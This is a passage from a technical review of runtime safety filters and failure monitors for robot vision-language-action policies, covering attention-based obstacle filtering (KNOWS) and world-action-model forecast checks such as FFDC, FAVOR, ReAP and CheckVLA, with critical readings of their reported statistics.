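The third step keeps the robot safe when the head's output is ambiguous, but it can delay the task. If the head doesn't clearly favor the cup or the plate, the filter keeps the gripper away from both and the robot waits. The paper doesn't explain what happens to a cup the gripper is already holding once attention has moved to the plate. If the cup counted as an obstacle again, the barrier condition would require the gripper to move away from the cup it is holding.

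The head only selects the target. Cameras and a separate segmentation model provide the shapes and positions, and the engineer supplies the rule for how the gripper responds to commands. The method doesn't require π0.5 to predict what will happen to the glass.

### Moving and static obstacles

The researchers added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves into the robot's way for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a filter modelled on AEGIS, which gets one obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. Each row covers 200 episodes, and all figures are percentages. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

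| Obstacle and suite | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Collisions, KNOWS | Safe success, fixed obstacle | Safe success, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, Spatial | 84.5 | 62 | 29 | 34 | 54.5 |
| Moving, Object | 48.5 | 50 | 14 | 40 | 70.5 |
| Moving, Goal | 90 | 90.5 | 30.5 | 9.5 | 63.5 |
| Moving, Long | 82 | 80.5 | 34 | 18.5 | 34.5 |
| Near the target (level I), Spatial | 86.5 | 26 | 32.5 | 61 | 53 |
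| Near the target, Object | 83 | 4 | 6.5 | 73 | 70.5 |
| Near the target, Goal | 95 | 9 | 10 | 82 | 81 |
| Near the target, Long | 86 | 32 | 45.5 | 36.5 | 35 |
| In the path (level II), Spatial | 88 | 34.5 | 27 | 63.5 | 70 |
| In the path, Object | 72 | 11 | 17.5 | 80 | 69 |
| In the path, Goal | 64.5 | 36 | 41 | 36.5 | 52 |
| In the path, Long | 83.5 | 14 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 24 |

When the obstacle moves, the fixed filter does little to prevent collisions. On three of the four suites, its collision rate is within two percentage points of the rate with no filter. KNOWS lowers the average collision rate from 71 to 27 per cent.

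That gain may have little to do with attention. KNOWS differs from the fixed filter in how it picks obstacles and in tracking them, and tracking alone could account for most of the improvement. Agarwal's filter identifies the hazard once and then follows it with optical flow, without using attention. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, its collision rate averaged 27 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for AEGIS and 66 per cent without a filter. The hazards moved differently in the two studies, so the matching 27 per cent is a coincidence, but Agarwal's result shows that a filter can handle moving objects without using the policy's internals.

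With static obstacles, where tracking gives no advantage, KNOWS had more collisions than the fixed filter in seven of eight settings. Most of those differences could be chance, but those on the Long suite are too large to be. The fixed filter had exact positions from the simulator, whereas KNOWS estimated them from images, so perception errors may explain part of the gap. Long tasks also have several targets in turn, which gives the head more opportunities to exempt the wrong object. Running KNOWS with the same tracker but the true target would separate the two causes, and the researchers don't report such a test.

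SafeLIBERO may also understate the method's benefit. Each scene has one planted obstacle, so a filter that guards only that object does almost as well as one that guards everything except the target. Guarding everything except the target would help much more on a crowded kitchen counter, as long as the segmentation model recognised everything there. However, KNOWS protects only the gripper, unlike the filter from Wilkinson and colleagues.

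### Whether it fits into a 50-millisecond step

The robot takes 20 steps a second, so each step lasts 50 milliseconds. The filter took an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step: 19.3 for segmentation, 9.1 for locating the objects, 9.4 for choosing the target, 11.4 for solving the quadratic program, and a small remainder for extracting the attention.

The policy needs another 243 milliseconds for each chunk, of which the robot executes eight commands, or about 30 milliseconds per step. The researchers conclude that the system keeps up with the control rate, but

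$$49.3 + \frac{243}{8} \approx 79.7 \text{ milliseconds},$$

which allows only 12 or 13 steps a second if one follows the other. To reach 20, the policy and the filter have to run at the same time. The measurements came from a workstation with two graphics cards, one for each, so this is possible. The filter would then have 0.7 milliseconds to spare on an average step, and any slower step would miss its deadline. The policy would also have to start on the next chunk while the robot still had about five commands left.

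Averages like these can include long pauses. Agarwal's whole system averages only 20.3 milliseconds per step on a laptop, but the robot still waits 177 milliseconds at the end of every chunk unless the policy computes the next one in advance. A simulator can pause until the next command arrives, so collision rates in simulation don't measure how such delays would affect a real arm with a moving obstacle.

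Fast implementations of attention never store the attention weights, so KNOWS saves the inputs to layer 12 and recalculates the one map it needs, which takes only 0.8 milliseconds per policy call. The map changes only when the policy runs, about every 0.4 seconds at full speed. That is probably frequent enough for a target, and KNOWS updates the obstacles' positions at every step. Recalculating the map requires the model's weights, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

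### A practical margin

For a gripper with centre $c_R$ and an obstacle with centre $c_O$, KNOWS uses the barrier function

$$h = n\cdot(c_R - c_O) - r_R - r_O,$$

where $n$ is a direction of length 1. The first term is the distance between the centres along $n$, and $r_R$ and $r_O$ are how far the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids extend in that direction. The researchers call this a "practical safety margin" and not a formal certificate, because they obtained it by adding two conditions that the original theory requires separately.

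They are more cautious than necessary on that point. If $h$ is positive, a flat plane fits between the two ellipsoids, as in AEGIS. The sum is positive exactly when some position of the plane satisfies both original conditions.

KNOWS is still right not to claim a guarantee, for other reasons. The ellipsoids may not enclose the real objects. The quadratic program uses a linear approximation of $h$, and a separate controller turns the corrected command into joint motion with some error. The constraint also has no term for the obstacle's own speed. An obstacle approaching at 50 millimetres a second gets 2.5 millimetres closer in each step, and the filter responds only after it receives the new position. If it then finds no acceptable command, it stops the arm, which doesn't prevent a collision if the obstacle keeps approaching.

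### Attention as a warning

The same head may also give early signs of failure. The researchers recorded its attention in 80 episodes from the Long suite, 44 of them successful, while the fixed-obstacle filter controlled collisions. The density of attention on the current target separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.70 over whole episodes. The AUROC rose to 0.89 when they used only the part before the first object was picked up or the first third of the episode, whichever ended sooner. Attention on the destination over the same early period scored 0.55, so the result doesn't just reflect how concentrated the attention was.

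With 36 failures, the score of 0.89 is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction. "Early" means the first third of an episode, which lasts nine seconds if the robot never picks anything up and the episode runs to its limit of 550 steps. That is long enough for several missed grasps. While the robot was working, a monitor couldn't determine when that third would end. The episodes also cover several tasks, and part of the score may come from differences between easy and hard tasks.

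Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, built an alarm that uses only attention. They studied NaVILA, a navigation model with 1,024 heads that receives a written route and a series of past images. In some heads, early images attend to the beginning of the instruction and later images to the end, so attention moves through the text as the robot moves along the route. They ranked these heads by how much their focus changed when the robot left its route in training episodes, and kept the top three.

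Their score compares the entropy $E_t$ of the attention with its average over the previous ten steps:

$$R_t = \frac{E_t}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} E_{t-i}}.$$

The alarm sounds when $R_t$ stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. In buildings used in training, it flagged 44.6 per cent of episodes in which the robot left the route and 11.7 per cent of those in which it did not. In new buildings, the figures were 41.9 and 9.6 per cent. A simple rule triggered when the robot stops making progress caught 24.5 per cent of the off-route episodes in training buildings and 29.6 per cent in new ones, with about half as many false alarms.

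Jeong and colleagues interpret a high score as a sudden loss of focus, but their threshold is below 1, so attention that stayed as focused as before would also trigger the alarm after nine steps. The detector may therefore react partly to how long an episode lasts, and they don't compare it with a step counter. Nine steps take about half a minute on their robot, which queries NaVILA about once every three seconds. After an alarm, a small separate policy drives the robot back to the last position the monitor classified as safe. NaVILA's context isn't reset, though, and Jeong and colleagues warn that the model can repeat the mistake.

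### When the policy goes for the wrong object

Suppose someone asks for the blue cup and π0.5 reaches for the green one. If the head attends to the object the arm is approaching, KNOWS exempts the green cup and guards the blue one, so the filter allows the mistake and keeps the gripper away from the cup the person wanted. If the head attends to the object named in the instruction, KNOWS exempts the blue cup and stops the gripper just short of the green one, which is a safe failure. The four episodes used to choose the head can't distinguish these cases, because the robot normally approaches the requested object.

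π0.5 makes this kind of mistake often outside its familiar tasks. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, examined 60 instructions on which π0.5 failed at least once, none of them from its fine-tuning tasks. For 22 per cent of these instructions, it took a different object from the one named, such as a can instead of the milk. For another 50 per cent it misread a spatial description, for instance by taking the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle one on the table.

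The mistake is even more common when a familiar scene suggests a different task. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO scenes unchanged but asked π0.5 for a different visible object. It went for the original target in 86.5 per cent of trials and the requested object in 13 per cent. On a real arm, the figures were 80.8 and 10.8 per cent. Yet a linear probe could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the model's activations. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found that the gripper keeps moving toward objects from the training task when the instruction changes.

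An experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, is more directly relevant to KNOWS. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. In 121 of 200 episodes, π0.5 first closed its gripper where the requested object used to be, and in only 42 on the object itself. The attention from the words that name the object still moved to its new position. π0.5 had apparently located the object but usually followed a habit tied to the instruction.

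Zhang and colleagues then prevented the action positions from reading the instruction directly, so the instruction could reach them only through the image. By a stricter count, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 of 200. But the attention from the action positions to the moved object, the kind KNOWS relies on, hardly changed. So in π0.5 this attention can stay much the same while the arm goes somewhere else. They did not single out layer 12, head 3, which may follow the arm more closely. Recording that head in the same scenes would show whether it does.

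They also found that action attention to the requested object weakens with distance and concentrates near the gripper. If the head in KNOWS behaves this way, an obstacle could draw attention just because the gripper is passing it, and the barrier function could stop avoiding it when a collision is most likely.

An engineer could make KNOWS exempt an object only if an object detector, given the instruction, picks the same object as the attention head. With the two cups, the detector and the head would disagree whenever the head followed the arm, and the gripper would stop before reaching the green cup. Some things, such as hands and knives the robot has no reason to touch, could stay on the list of obstacles regardless of the head's output. Nobody has tested these additions with KNOWS, and the detector check would also stop the robot whenever the detector was wrong.

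Another option is to train the signal into the policy. *GuidedVLA* (2026) uses outlines of the relevant objects to train chosen heads to attend to them. This should help the heads find the requested object more reliably, but the experiment with swapped objects shows that the arm may still go elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues correct the policy's motion instead. At each refinement step, their method strengthens the influence that reaches the action through the image and removes the instruction's direct influence. Task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent in the scenes with swapped objects from LIBERO's Object suite, and fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent on the original tasks. The method adds two evaluations of the action expert to every refinement step, which would add to the policy's 243 milliseconds. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right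 place.

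## World action models: comparing the predicted future with the real one

Unlike the attention head in KNOWS, which only indicates an object, a world action model (WAM) predicts what will happen to it. Along with each action chunk, a WAM generates future camera images, or compressed versions of them, which a monitor can compare with the real images as the robot moves. If the image predicted for one second ahead shows a plate in the gripper but the real image at that time shows an empty gripper, the rest of the chunk probably no longer makes sense.

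An ordinary VLA doesn't predict the future, so a monitor has no forecast to compare with what happens. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves purely reactive VLAs out of its survey because they make no such prediction. Some world action models (WAMs) also skip the forecast at run time to save computation, so a monitor has nothing to check, just as when developers discard a predictor after training.

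### Two ways to produce a future and an action

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, distinguish two designs. A joint-prediction WAM, such as Cosmos-Policy, generates future observations $o$ and actions $a$ together:

$$p(o_{\text{future}},\, a_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction. An inverse-dynamics WAM, such as LingBot-VA, generates the future first and then infers actions that would bring it about:

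$$p(o_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, \ell)\;\; p(a_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{future}}).$$

In the inverse-dynamics design, the model generates the images without using the actions. The images are a plan, showing how the scene should develop if the task goes well. If the network then infers the wrong motion, the error doesn't appear in the images. Training a joint model encourages the images and actions to match but doesn't guarantee that they will.

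A monitor can use the forecast before the robot moves, for instance by checking whether several sampled futures agree. The robot can still choose another action chunk at that point, but the check relies only on the model's own output. Once the robot is moving, the monitor can compare the forecast with real images, but by then the robot has carried out some of the actions.

### FFDC: deciding when to replan

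World action models (WAMs) are slow, so developers like to run long chunks of actions, which can go wrong halfway through. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small network called FFDC that checks during a 64-action chunk whether the robot should continue. It receives the newest camera image, the predicted images just before and after the present moment, the next planned actions, and features computed from the instruction. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the robot replans when this falls below 0.5.

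The WAM's outputs stay in memory, so each check encodes only one new image and takes 0.015 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. SGAC, a method that reruns the policy and compares the new actions with the old ones, takes 1.9 seconds.

FFDC is a yes-or-no classifier. Its positive training examples came from demonstrations and a few successful runs. Its negative examples came from a few failed runs and from demonstrations whose actions the researchers had corrupted by swapping some of them, reversing the gripper command, adding noise to the second half or shrinking the last movements. These corrupted examples combine wrong actions with a normal scene. When a plate slips, however, the actions were fine until the scene changed, so the network can learn about slips only from the failed runs. The researchers acknowledge that their data may not cover the variety of real deviations.

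FFDC was tested on 50 simulated two-armed tasks from RoboTwin, with 100 runs per task. The table shows the results with randomised scenes. The base model is a world action model called Motus. The fixed 64-action version and FFDC both use a copy of Motus retrained for longer action chunks.

| Method | Success, per cent | WAM calls per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-action chunks | 85.7 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
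| Retrained, fixed 16-action chunks | 83.8 | 4.8 | 22.0 |
| Retrained, fixed 64-action chunks | 87.4 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| Replan when pixels differ | 85.1 | 2.0 | 31.0 |
| Replan when compressed images differ | 85.4 | 1.8 | 16.6 |
| FFDC | 88.2 | 1.7 | 16.2 |

About two thirds of FFDC's gain over the base model comes from the retraining. The check itself adds 0.8 points over running fixed 64-action chunks, a difference that could be due to chance even with 5,000 runs per method. The simple image-difference triggers did worse than never checking. Replanning at the wrong moment evidently hurts performance, and the retrained model also did worse when it replanned every 16 actions.

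On the five hardest tasks, the success rate was 76.4 per cent with the full FFDC, 71.6 per cent without the predicted images and 72.4 per cent without the real one. With fixed 64-action chunks, it was 74.0 per cent. FFDC needs both kinds of image to compare prediction with reality, so removing either should lower the success rate if the comparison matters, as it did here. But with 500 runs per version, differences of this size could just about be due to chance.

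The effect was larger on a real two-armed robot, a Unitree G1D. Over six tasks, such as stacking bowls and clearing a table, FFDC succeeded in 75.0 per cent of runs, compared with 65.8 for the base model and 61.7 for fixed 64-action chunks. Judging by the percentages, each task seems to have been run 20 times. If so, the gain over fixed chunks is probably real, but the gain over the base model could be chance. FFDC also finished in 41 seconds on average, half the base model's time. Checking may have helped more here because real motors and contacts are less predictable than simulated ones.

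In simulation, FFDC predicted episode failure with an AUROC of 0.786. That is useful for deciding when to replan, but the same WAM produces the new plan. If it mistook a glass for part of the tap the first time, it may well do so again.

### Measuring consistency

Ruan and colleagues asked whether the match between predicted and real images says anything about success. They defined action-state consistency as

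$$c_t = e^{-\alpha\, d(o_{t+\Delta},\, \hat o_{t+\Delta})},$$

where $\hat o_{t+\Delta}$ is the prediction for $\Delta$ steps ahead, $o_{t+\Delta}$ is what the camera then shows, $d$ is the mean squared difference between compressed images, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A perfect prediction scores 1. They averaged the score over each episode and standardised it within each task, so that a detector couldn't gain by recognising which tasks were hard.

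The AUROC was 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, but these figures cover only "consistency-aligned" tasks, where successful episodes had a higher average consistency than failed ones. Selecting tasks this way partly guarantees the result, since even a random score would average higher for successes on about half of the tasks.

The study also allows a rough estimate for all tasks. The average scores of successes and failures were $D = 0.76$ standard deviations apart for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

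$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.70 and 0.76. So consistency carries some information about success, but less than the headline figures suggest, and an engineer would have to find out task by task whether it points in the right direction.

### Background collapse

On some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed episodes were more consistent than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues traced this to what they call background collapse. The robot stalls, perhaps because the policy behaves as if the task were finished or because the object has left the camera's view. From then on, the predicted and real scenes are both nearly static, so they match almost perfectly and the stalled robot looks reliable.

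The amount the compressed image changed over each prediction interval correlated negatively with consistency (−0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA), so scenes with more motion tended to score worse. A robot doing a difficult, useful task such as pouring can therefore look less trustworthy than one that has stopped moving without finishing its task.

Dividing the prediction error by the amount of motion could keep a monitor from rating a stalled robot as reliable. Suppose a stalled scene changes by 0.01 per step and the prediction is off by 0.005, while a moving scene changes by 0.2 and the prediction is off by 0.05. The stalled robot's raw error is a tenth of the moving robot's, but as a share of the motion it is twice as large, at 50 per cent against 25. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) corrects its warning signals in this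 way, but it usually divides by the average motion for a task, which wouldn't change when one robot stalls. The running estimate it uses during data collection might work better for a monitor, but it could also flag a robot that has good reason to wait.

A progress probe would be a natural complement, because its lag grows while the robot stands still.

### A colour change can look more surprising than a wrong action

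Researchers often treat a large prediction error as a sign that something physically unexpected has happened. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this by changing one thing at a time and measuring how much the error rose. The tests used separate world models rather than world action models, but the error works the same way in both.

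When the world model DINO-WM was given the wrong action in PushT, a simulated block-pushing task, its prediction error rose by 0.003. Changing the colours of the scene, with every object in the same place, raised the error by 0.050. For a related model, JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.003 and 0.017. The colour change was compared with a still scene and the wrong action with a moving one. Moving scenes start with a higher error, so the total error was still higher for the wrong action. A robot in a kitchen has to deal with both kinds of change at once, and a monitor with a fixed threshold could raise an alarm when the light changes colour but miss a wrong movement when little is moving.

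Another experiment showed V-JEPA 2, a large video model, a rendered ball above either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or fell past it, so stopping was physically normal only over the platform and falling only over the opening. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so a ball that fell through the platform scored as less surprising than one that came to rest on it. Hristov and colleagues then set a threshold using separate scenes, and it flagged about 69 per cent of the physically normal clips.

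Stillness does not always make prediction easy. The average error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model rose when real clips of colliding objects were replaced with a single repeated frame. Background collapse may therefore affect some models and scoring methods more than others.

### Using the predicted future for recovery

When execution departs from the forecast, the forecast still shows what the robot was trying to achieve. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, use it as a target for recovery. Their system, FAVOR, works with an inverse-dynamics version of Fast-WAM:

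1. It stores the predicted images as "anchors", one for every few actions.
2. When the robot reaches the time of an anchor, a trained verifier compares it with the real image, taking into account the actions the robot has carried out.
3. If the verifier raises an alarm, the robot drops the rest of the chunk. A vision-language model receives the anchor, the current image and the task, and writes a short correction such as "pick up the orange juice bottle".
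4. The WAM carries out the correction and then returns to the original task.

The WAM largely ignores its instructions, so a correction alone has little effect. Its attention maps are nearly the same with the normal instruction and with an empty one. FAVOR therefore exaggerates the difference the instruction makes at each step of image generation:

$$\hat v = v(\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[v(\ell_{\text{corr}}) - v(\varnothing)\big],$$

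where $v$ is the direction in which the network refines the images, $\varnothing$ is an empty instruction and $\ell_{\text{corr}}$ the correction. In one example with the correction "pick up the cup", ordinary generation ($\gamma = 1$) ignored it. At $\gamma = 3$ the predicted arm left its old path without grasping anything, and at $\gamma = 5$ it grasped the cup.

The verifier separated failed from successful LIBERO episodes with an AUROC of 0.992. At a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of successes, it caught 97 per cent of failures. Simple distances between the anchor and the real image had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 but caught only 68 to 74 per cent of failures. As with FFDC, a trained comparison does better than a raw difference. All these methods score an episode by its highest value, so failed episodes may have scored higher partly because they were longer.

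For this WAM, recovery was much less successful than detection. With FAVOR, task success rose from 97.85 to 98.10 per cent on LIBERO and from 72.60 to 72.98 per cent on the harder LIBERO-Plus. Both gains could be due to chance. Failures on LIBERO fell only from 86 to 76 in 4,000 runs, although the verifier can detect nearly all such failures. Replanning after the same alarms without a correction raised success only to 97.92 per cent on LIBERO and not at all on LIBERO-Plus.

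FAVOR also assumes that the WAM's plan is correct. If the WAM plans to pick up the green cup instead of the blue one and does so smoothly, the verifier will find no mismatch.

### Judging a chunk before the robot moves

Ruan and colleagues also tried to choose a good future in advance. The WAM samples eight predicted futures, each paired with an action chunk. The method averages the eight predicted images and picks the pair whose image is closest to the average. Success rose from 66.6 to 67.3 per cent on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and from 90.2 to 93.0 per cent on RoboTwin. With roughly 1,200 runs on RoboCasa and 500 on RoboTwin, either gain could be due to chance. The method relies on errors cancelling out in the average, so it cannot detect an error that all eight samples share, such as leaving out the same glass.

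*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to predict the future. It first trains a detector to estimate from camera images how likely the current episode is to fail. It then trains a predictor that takes the detector's compressed image and the proposed action chunk and estimates what the compressed image will be after the chunk. The detector scores this predicted image as if it were real, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high. The alarm can therefore come before the robot starts the chunk.

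Their main measure averages two values: the share of successful episodes with no alarm and, for failed episodes, the fraction of the episode remaining when the alarm sounds. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises it immediately.

| Policy and test | Best other monitor | Present risk only | Predicted risk only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
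| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

ReAP beats the other monitors in all four settings, but predicting future risk adds little. Using the predicted risk improves results by only 0.005 to 0.014 over using the present risk, which ignores the proposed actions.

The researchers tested the role of the actions more directly with OpenVLA. The predictor's score fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when they gave it actions from another run of the same task, so it does use the actions. The score fell further, to 0.520, when they retrained the predictor with all actions set to zero. This drop is harder to interpret, because the retrained predictor still received the current image and should have been able to match the detector's 0.671. A training problem probably contributed to the low score,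 along with the missing actions.

On a real robot running π0.5, ReAP had the best score on stacking plates and picking up cubes, while SAFE's MLP scored slightly higher on folding cloth. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67, so a robot could run it before every chunk.

### What a separate world model adds

A WAM's forecast comes from the same network as its actions, so one mistake can make both wrong. ReAP avoids this by training its predictor separately, as latent safety filters do for reachability. Two other monitors also use separate world models, and their results help show how useful this independence is.

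*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitors a policy based on π0.5 that runs actions in chunks of 50. As each image arrives, a world model uses the actions the policy has already committed to to predict compressed versions of the next few images. A second network estimates risk from how the mismatch between predicted and real images changes over time, since a shadow or a brief contact may cause a single large error. If the risk crosses a conformal threshold, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk while the robot carries out the next three actions.

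In simulated household tasks, the researchers physically disturbed the robot and measured the share of failures each monitor caught early enough to repair, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of successful runs. CheckVLA caught 77.9 per cent, and a probe on the policy's own features caught 68.6 per cent. A version of CheckVLA whose world model did not receive the actions caught 48.6 per cent, and one trained with shuffled actions caught 37.9 per cent. CheckVLA therefore outperformed the probe only when its world model was given the correct actions, which let it distinguish expected changes from unexplained ones.

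The researchers also compared the world model's risk score with the policy's uncertainty in ordinary runs without added disturbances. All figures are percentages.

| Policy's uncertainty | World model's risk | Share of episodes | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52 | 12 | 25 |
| High | Low | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Low | High | 25 | 48 | 48 |
| High | High | 9 | 45 | 16 |

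Nearly half of all failures happened when the policy was confident and the world model's risk was high. Risk was high in 34 per cent of the episodes, which contained 65 per cent of the failures. The policy's uncertainty was high in 23 per cent of the episodes, which contained 26 per cent of the failures, so using it to find failures was hardly better than picking episodes at random.

Some of this difference comes from timing rather than independence. The researchers measured the policy's uncertainty when it committed to the chunk, before anything had slipped, whereas the world model received later images. Running the policy again for every image would make the comparison fairer but would take about 382 extra policy calls per episode. A separate model that needs little compute is useful partly because it can run at times when the policy can't.

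CheckVLA also achieved a higher task success rate, 36.1 per cent, than the 27.6 per cent of a policy that replanned at fixed intervals and made about as many calls. Better timing accounts for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point gain, and the rest comes from how the policy rewrites the chunk and from an added memory. The conformal guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention in a normal successful run. All the tests were in simulation.

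*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the sequence of forecasts from a separate world model to a classifier trained on successful and failed episodes, without comparing the forecasts with later images. The monitor needs only camera images and action chunks, so it could work with a hosted policy. It did about as well as the best alternative on the ten long LIBERO tasks, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.91 for SAFE's LSTM. On household tasks that lasted more than 8,000 steps on average, it reached 0.76 against 0.72. On real robots with four different policies, it scored between 0.79 and 0.93.

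The researchers also trained Foresight on one policy's runs and tested it on another's. A monitor trained on π0.5 scored 0.94 on ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers after missing an object, for instance by picking up the next object and then returning to the one it missed, while ACT usually fails after such a miss. A monitor trained only on ACT would treat the recovery as a failure, so a monitor can depend on a policy's behavior even if it doesn't use the policy's weights.

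A separate world model also doesn't help when the robot reaches for the wrong cup. If it is accurate and receives the same action chunk, it will predict that cup in the gripper, and the next images will match the prediction. It usually uses the same cameras as the policy, so neither model can react to a glass hidden behind a pot.

### Does the predicted future depend on the action?

A world model's forecast can look realistic and still be useless for judging an action, because the model may predict much the same future whatever action it receives. Hansen and Wang call this failure action-marginalized hallucination. They test for it by shuffling the actions and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If the error barely rises, the model is generating a typical video of the task rather than predicting what the action would do.

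In one study, the errors of a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks were concentrated in situations with little training data. Recordings used to train household robots contain few examples of damage, because demonstrators rarely knock over glasses. Given an action chunk that drives the forearm into a glass, a world model trained on those recordings might predict that the arm will reach the sink with the glass still standing.

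Wang, Cheng and colleagues separate "plausible" world models, whose futures look right, from "controllable" ones, whose futures change correctly when the action changes. Experiments with ReAP and CheckVLA show that their predictors use the actions, but these experiments mostly tested actions that a policy had proposed. Before relying on a forecast to protect the glass, an engineer would also have to test the predictor on recorded collisions and check that it shows the glass falling when the commands make it fall. A standard inverse-dynamics WAM can't be tested this way, because it generates the images before it chooses any actions. Its image of an upright glass shows the planned outcome, and the arm may still knock the glass over.
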